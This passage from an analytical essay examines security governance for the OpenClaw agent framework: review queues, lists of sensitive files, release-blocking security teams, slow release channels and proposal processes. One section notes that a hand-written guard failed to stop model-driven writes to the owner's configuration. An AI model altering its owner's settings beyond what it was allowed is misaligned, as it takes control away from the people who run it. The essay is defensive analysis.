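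The simplest model of a queue, M/M/1, treats the six reviewers as one very fast reviewer who needs an average of 10 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. It assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times vary at random. The average time from arrival to completion is the review time divided by the share of capacity that is unused:

10 minutes ÷ (1 − 40/48) = 60 minutes

The average is therefore six times the review time, and it rises steeply as the team gets busier.

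| Sensitive changes a day | Capacity used | Multiple of the review time | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83% | 6 | 1 hour |
| 46 | 96% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 47.2 | 98% | 60 | 10 hours |

With 15% more changes, the average time is four times as long. The model underestimates these times a little because it assumes six people can combine to finish one review in 10 minutes. If each review occupies one person for an hour, the averages are about 1.6 hours at 40 changes a day and 4.5 hours at 46.

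The list will also miss some sensitive changes. If 2% of the other 360 touch something sensitive, about seven a day, or 50 a week, merge without a security review. Correcting the list would give the six reviewers about 47 changes a day and raise the average wait to 10 working hours.

OpenClaw is busier than this invented project, with 519 merges a day. A tenth of those would be 52, more than these six people could review. A tenth may also be too low for an agent framework. The gateway, messaging connections, command rules and tool-call handling account for more than 80% of the OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, and those parts make up much of what the program does.

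### How a list of sensitive files fails

A list can also go out of date. OpenClaw relied on a hand-written list to guard against models changing the owner's settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the settings outgrew the list, which left some sensitive ones unprotected. A list of files will also go out of date unless somebody updates it whenever the code is reorganised.

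A project can avoid this by treating every file as sensitive until someone marks it as ordinary. Forgotten files then get reviewed instead of skipping review, which is safer but takes more of the reviewers' time.

The list itself needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can reclassify their own change. Of the 645 valid CODEOWNERS files that Lulla and colleagues examined, only 16 had a rule specifically for the CODEOWNERS file, although broader rules covered it in many others.

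Strict review may also discourage some good fixes. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged people's security changes 4.3 percentage points less often than people's other changes, and agents' security changes 15.8 points less often than agents' other changes. They suspect that reviewers react to the perceived risk of agents' security changes as well as to their size. A project that demands more evidence for sensitive code should expect some contributors to give up. An owner's approval also doesn't guarantee that code is secure. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who were told to look for security flaws still missed about half of them.

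### A security team that can stop or withdraw a release

Kubernetes has a committee that handles vulnerability reports for the whole project, and Apache's central team can block the releases of a project that neglects its reports. An agent framework could give one team both powers:

1. The team reads private reports and keeps a list of unfixed flaws.
2. Before each release, the member on duty either clears it or holds it and gives a reason in writing.
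3. A hold ends after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, unless a second member renews it.
4. If a serious flaw appears after a release, the team makes the installer offer the previous version again, publishes a corrected one and warns users.

The time limit would stop one cautious person from blocking the project indefinitely, and the written reason would let others check the decision.

OpenClaw already has strong automatic checks that can stop a release. Its *Release policy* requires the release lead to decide whether each failed test shows a real problem or a random failure, and a selected test that keeps failing blocks the release. Known malware in an outside package also stops publication, but an advisory about a vulnerable package never does, whatever its severity. OpenClaw records the advisory, ships the release and fixes the problem later.

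That rule is defensible for most advisories. GitHub has been reviewing about 39 a day across all projects, and many don't affect the programs that use the vulnerable package. A project that stopped for every advisory would rarely release anything, including its own security fixes. But the rule also covers critical flaws that attackers could exploit through OpenClaw, and a security team could make exceptions for those.

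OpenClaw's public rules don't mention a security team with this power, though somebody may have it, since the emergency procedures are in a private document. OpenClaw's *Release Branches* asks maintainers who want a fix in a particular release to tag Steinberger, so that whoever runs the release can make an explicit decision. A security team that had to go through Steinberger, the founder, could only give advice.

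Individual severity ratings are a poor guide to when to act, so a security team should also consider how flaws combine. OpenClaw handles medium- and low-severity incidents in its normal release process, but attackers could combine three flaws, each of moderate or high severity, to run commands without logging in.

The team's main drawback is the staffing it needs. Keeping someone on duty at every hour of the week would take more than four full-time people, although volunteers on call could do it more cheaply. Small projects can't provide even two people. Django OAuth Toolkit's *Security Vulnerability Response and Release Process* assigns one maintainer to coordinate each security release and calls for someone other than the author to review the fix "whenever availability allows". A two-day hold would delay about 1,000 changes at OpenClaw's pace, some of them security fixes.

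Withdrawing a release is much less effective than stopping it before it is published. OpenClaw never replaces a published version, so a correction needs a new version number. Making the installer offer the previous version protects people who have not yet updated, but not those who have. A bad version can spread widely within hours, as LiteLLM's did. Going back to the previous version also undoes the release's other changes, so it could reopen flaws they had fixed.

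There is no direct evidence that projects with such a team ship fewer flaws. The best argument for having the team is that someone other than the person who wants to release has to agree to the release.

### A smaller core with features in add-ons

A project can reduce the amount of code that every user has to trust, instead of reviewing faster. The maintainers define an interface between a feature and the core, move the feature into a plugin and release it as a separate package. Users install only the plugins they need.

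OpenClaw has been doing this since at least the spring of 2026. Steinberger says it gives attackers less code to target, reduces the number of outside packages the core uses, and makes the boundary between trusted and less trusted code clearer. A poisoned outside package then has fewer routes to users. Plugins can also add protection. With OpenAI's Codex plugged in to run GPT models, users get Codex's checks on individual actions instead of approving each request themselves or letting everything through.

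The project's most experienced people have to define the interfaces, and their decisions are hard to undo. After each stable release, OpenClaw's maintainers must record every part of the interface that plugins can use, so that nobody removes one by mistake. An interface that turns out to be unsafe therefore lasts longer than ordinary code.

Moving features out of the core can remove only some of its security problems. Of the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, about 31% concerned messaging connections, skills or plugins, which can be kept outside the core. Most of the rest concerned the gateway, the command rules, the handling of tool calls and the sandbox, which have to stay in it.

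Moving a feature out of the core into a plugin also doesn't make it safer for the people who use it. A flaw in the WhatsApp connection exposes someone who talks to their agent on WhatsApp just as much when the connection is a plugin. The move benefits people who don't use WhatsApp. If volunteers take over a plugin from the core team, its users may be worse off, because fewer people are likely to review it.

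The largest risk of a smaller core is that users replace an official feature with an add-on from a stranger. ClawHub has carried malicious skills, so a smaller core helps only if the project keeps reviewing the add-ons that most people need. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* seems to address this risk. It treats changes to how plugins install and update as likely to affect many users, and asks maintainers to discuss any plan to add, remove or move out a plugin.

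Nobody has measured whether OpenClaw's smaller core has led to fewer vulnerabilities. Reports fell over the same months, but the maintainers were also fixing hundreds of flaws and tightening settings.

### A fast release channel beside a slower one

Many projects offer a second release channel for people who prefer fewer changes. The email program Thunderbird has a monthly release and an annual one with extended support. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, has a long-term line that receives only bug fixes that don't break existing programs, according to Deno's *Stability and releases*.

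OpenClaw added a slower channel in the summer of 2026. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* describes how it works:

1. Once a month, the maintainers take an earlier version as a base. The first slow release, 2026.6.33, used the code of 2026.6.11.
2. They copy security and reliability fixes from later versions into it, a process called backporting.
3. They publish further corrections to it for at least a month.
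4. When the next monthly version appears, support for the old one ends.

Users of the slow channel avoid most attacks that somebody notices quickly. PyPI blocked LiteLLM's malicious versions within hours, so anyone a month behind would never have received them. A month's delay would barely have helped against the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for 33 days. The delay also helps with only some ordinary mistakes. Users of the fast channel will notice a crash within days, but they can miss a vulnerability because the program still works normally for them.

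The amount of work depends on how many fixes the maintainers have to copy to the slow channel. OpenClaw would have had to consider about 145 advisories a month at the spring's rate, and about 19 at the rate suggested by GitHub's figures for the following five months. Some flaws won't exist in the older code, but a fix may need rewriting and retesting where the fast channel's code has been reorganised. The maintainers copy fixes one at a time on separate branches, so a fix that nobody picks is missing from the slow channel even though it looks finished in the main code.

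People on the slow release channel need security fixes almost as soon as everyone else. Missing a fix is more dangerous than missing a feature, because the fix's release on the fast channel has already made the flaw public, and AI agents can use a published fix to develop an attack.

According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, the slow channel also doesn't install updates automatically, though it can notify users of them. If OpenClaw can't find the exact version it expects, the update fails rather than moving the user to another channel. Both rules suit a company that tests updates before using them. But a home user who chose the slow channel because it sounded safer could easily ignore the notices and run a version with known flaws for months.

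The slow channel covers the gateway, the official plugins and the Docker package, but not the phone and desktop apps or ClawHub. OpenClaw recommends the fast channel for most users, so most get little protection from the slow one. A month of support is also short. A company that wants to stay on one version for a year, as Thunderbird's users can, would need far more maintenance than OpenClaw now offers.

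### Written proposals with a deadline for changes to defaults

Code review can't settle whether agents should ask before running commands. A written proposal puts that question to people openly. It could work as follows:

1. The author describes the change, the users it affects, what an attacker might gain and how users can reverse it.
2. The project publishes the proposal where users and outside researchers can comment.
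3. A named person or group decides by a fixed date, such as 14 days later, and publishes the reasons and the main objections.
4. If nobody decides in time, a proposal to loosen a limit lapses.

The last rule matters because a project that sets a deadline must decide what happens if nobody responds. Treating silence as approval could let a founder loosen a default unnoticed during a busy fortnight, while always treating it as rejection would leave an unsafe default in place whenever people were too busy to discuss it. A project could therefore let proposals to tighten a limit take effect unless somebody objects, though this would break some users' installations without anybody having decided that the change was worth it.

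OpenClaw has an informal version of this. Its *Maintainer Handbook* lists changes that call for discussion first, including new settings, changes to new-user setup or the core's external dependencies, changes of more than about 30 files or 5,000 lines, and anything a maintainer is unsure about. Security issues go to a dedicated channel. The list doesn't explicitly include changes to existing defaults, and OpenClaw sets no deadline, doesn't say who decides and doesn't ask for a written record. The handbook warns against leaving these judgements to automatic checks, which it calls "backstops, not brains".

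The written trust model could go through the same process. Aniszczyk and colleagues advise maintainers to start by asking what they are building, how it can break, what they will do about it and how well they did. They also recommend documenting which configurations the project advises against, so that maintainers can cite the documentation when rejecting a report. A public proposal would let outsiders object before the maintainers ruled out a configuration.

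Most changes to defaults can wait for a proposal to be discussed. MCP's core maintainers consider proposals every two weeks. The version number 2026.6.11 suggests that OpenClaw made about 11 releases in June, so a two-week discussion might delay a change by about five releases. That delay is acceptable for a default that may last for years, but too long when attackers are already exploiting it, so the project needs an exception. The maintainers could change the default immediately and let the change expire after a month unless a proposal confirms it.

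Python's change to certificate checking shows that the method can tighten a default that people depend on. Outside researchers can also use the method, as OX Security could have done in its dispute over how MCP starts programs.

A proposal process fails most easily when people bypass it. A maintainer in a hurry can describe a new default as a bug fix, and with 519 merges a day nobody may notice. Models can also produce hundreds of proposals. MCP limits this by requiring a sponsor and a working prototype, but that excludes users who have good objections and can't program. The people most at risk from an unsafe default are also the least likely to read a proposal about it.

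### Paid reviewers and borrowed staff

Funding can add review capacity directly. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes the fourth session of the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which pays projects to improve their security. In that session, the fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects, including OpenClaw, LangChain and FastAPI. Each project received $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security checks, after six and 12 months. The course covered the basics of open-source security, threat modelling, secure coding, AI security and handling vulnerabilities. Participants could also consult GitHub's security specialists throughout the year.

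OpenClaw's maintainers wrote an incident response plan, began using more of GitHub's security tools, and audited the automated workflows that build and test their code. These steps are useful, given that the attack on LiteLLM went through its build system. The staged payments are sensible too, since projects have to show progress to receive the last $4,000. But GitHub runs the fund, chose which participants to quote, and gives no figures for vulnerabilities or repair times before and after projects took part.

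The $10,000 is also small compared with the work. It would buy 40 hours at the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014. In the invented example, where a review takes an hour, that would cover one day of sensitive changes. The fund is better seen as training for the people who already do the work.

Vulnerability reports take even more time. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each takes one to eight hours to review. OpenClaw received 12 reports a day in the spring, which would require 12 to 96 hours of review daily, or 1.5 to 12 full-time people. The OpenClaw Foundation employs six engineers, who also have other work.

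Sponsors can fill much more of the gap by lending staff. Tencent has provided full-time maintainers for security, and NVIDIA has contributed engineers' time. According to OpenClaw, the software company Atlassian and other business partners pushed for better audit records, clearer identity boundaries and safer handling of passwords and keys. Blacksmith supplies the computers that test each change.

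Borrowed staff tend to work on what their employers need. Steinberger wrote that most of the hardening deals with threats to multi-user installations, and that the team did it because companies now run OpenClaw in production. But the sandbox stayed off by default for people who run OpenClaw on a single machine. A sponsor can also withdraw its staff at any time, which would leave a sensitive path without an owner if its only owner worked for that sponsor.

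A project can also spend money on AI review, where a good model may matter more than elaborate instructions. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had a language model review five files, mostly permission code from agent projects, once with a detailed procedure and once with a simple request. A human reviewer had already found eight problems. In the first test, the model found two of the eight with the procedure and none with the simple request. When Kwon repeated the test in separate sessions, it found 6 out of 24 with the procedure and 5 out of 24 with the simple request. In a later test of 184 runs, the choice of model made more difference than the procedure, which did no better than a one-sentence request.

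Eight problems are too few to establish detection rates, and three of them concerned documentation. Still, the results give projects little reason to spend weeks writing review procedures for a model. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that an AI tool can quickly use up a whole budget on one task, and that projects without sponsors may not be able to afford it. OpenClaw gets its models free from OpenAI.

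### Which arrangements need each other and which conflict

Strict review by named owners depends on written proposals, because deciding which files are sensitive is itself a security decision. Taking a file off the list loosens a limit for everyone, so the project should have to explain the removal. Proposals for new settings could also state whether the setting belongs on a protected list. The *Maintainer Handbook* already calls for a conversation about new settings, so raising that question there might have prevented the flaw in OpenClaw's guard.

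Projects that merge quickly also need a security team that can respond when a bad change gets through. In the invented example, about seven sensitive changes a day skip review. The team can't find them all, but it can hold a release when one is discovered. If the release is already out, the team can move users to a slow channel, which has a recent version with the latest fixes. Without that channel, the team must either leave the flaw in place or bring back an older version with its own flaws.

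A smaller core can shorten the owners' queue by moving code out of sensitive paths, but some of the work moves to ClawHub's moderators, who already deal with hundreds of appeals a month. A smaller core is also hard to combine with a slow channel. OpenClaw keeps official plugins on the slow channel at the same version as the core, but plugins by other authors keep changing. A plugin that needs a newer core may stop working there, and its author has little reason to support a version that will disappear in a month.

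Requiring a written proposal before changing a default can delay urgent fixes, since some flaws can be fixed only that way. An exception that expires solves this. Without an end date, the exception would soon become the normal way to change defaults, because authors tend to think their own changes are urgent.

Two of the arrangements also conflict with founder-led governance. A security team can't stop a release if Steinberger can overrule its decision, and he can change any deadline he sets. The OpenClaw Foundation could give the team its own authority over releases and leave other technical decisions to Steinberger. He would have to agree to this, probably before an incident, since accepting a limit is much harder during an argument about a particular release.

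All of the arrangements except paid review take time from people who can review sensitive code, because they are mostly the same people who can copy fixes to the slow channel, stand by to hold releases, define plugin interfaces and answer proposals. If one of the six reviewers in the invented example moved to release duty, the other five could do 40 reviews a day. That equals the number of sensitive changes arriving each day, so the wait in the queue model would grow without limit. Adding a seventh reviewer to the original six would cut the average wait from an hour to 30 minutes.
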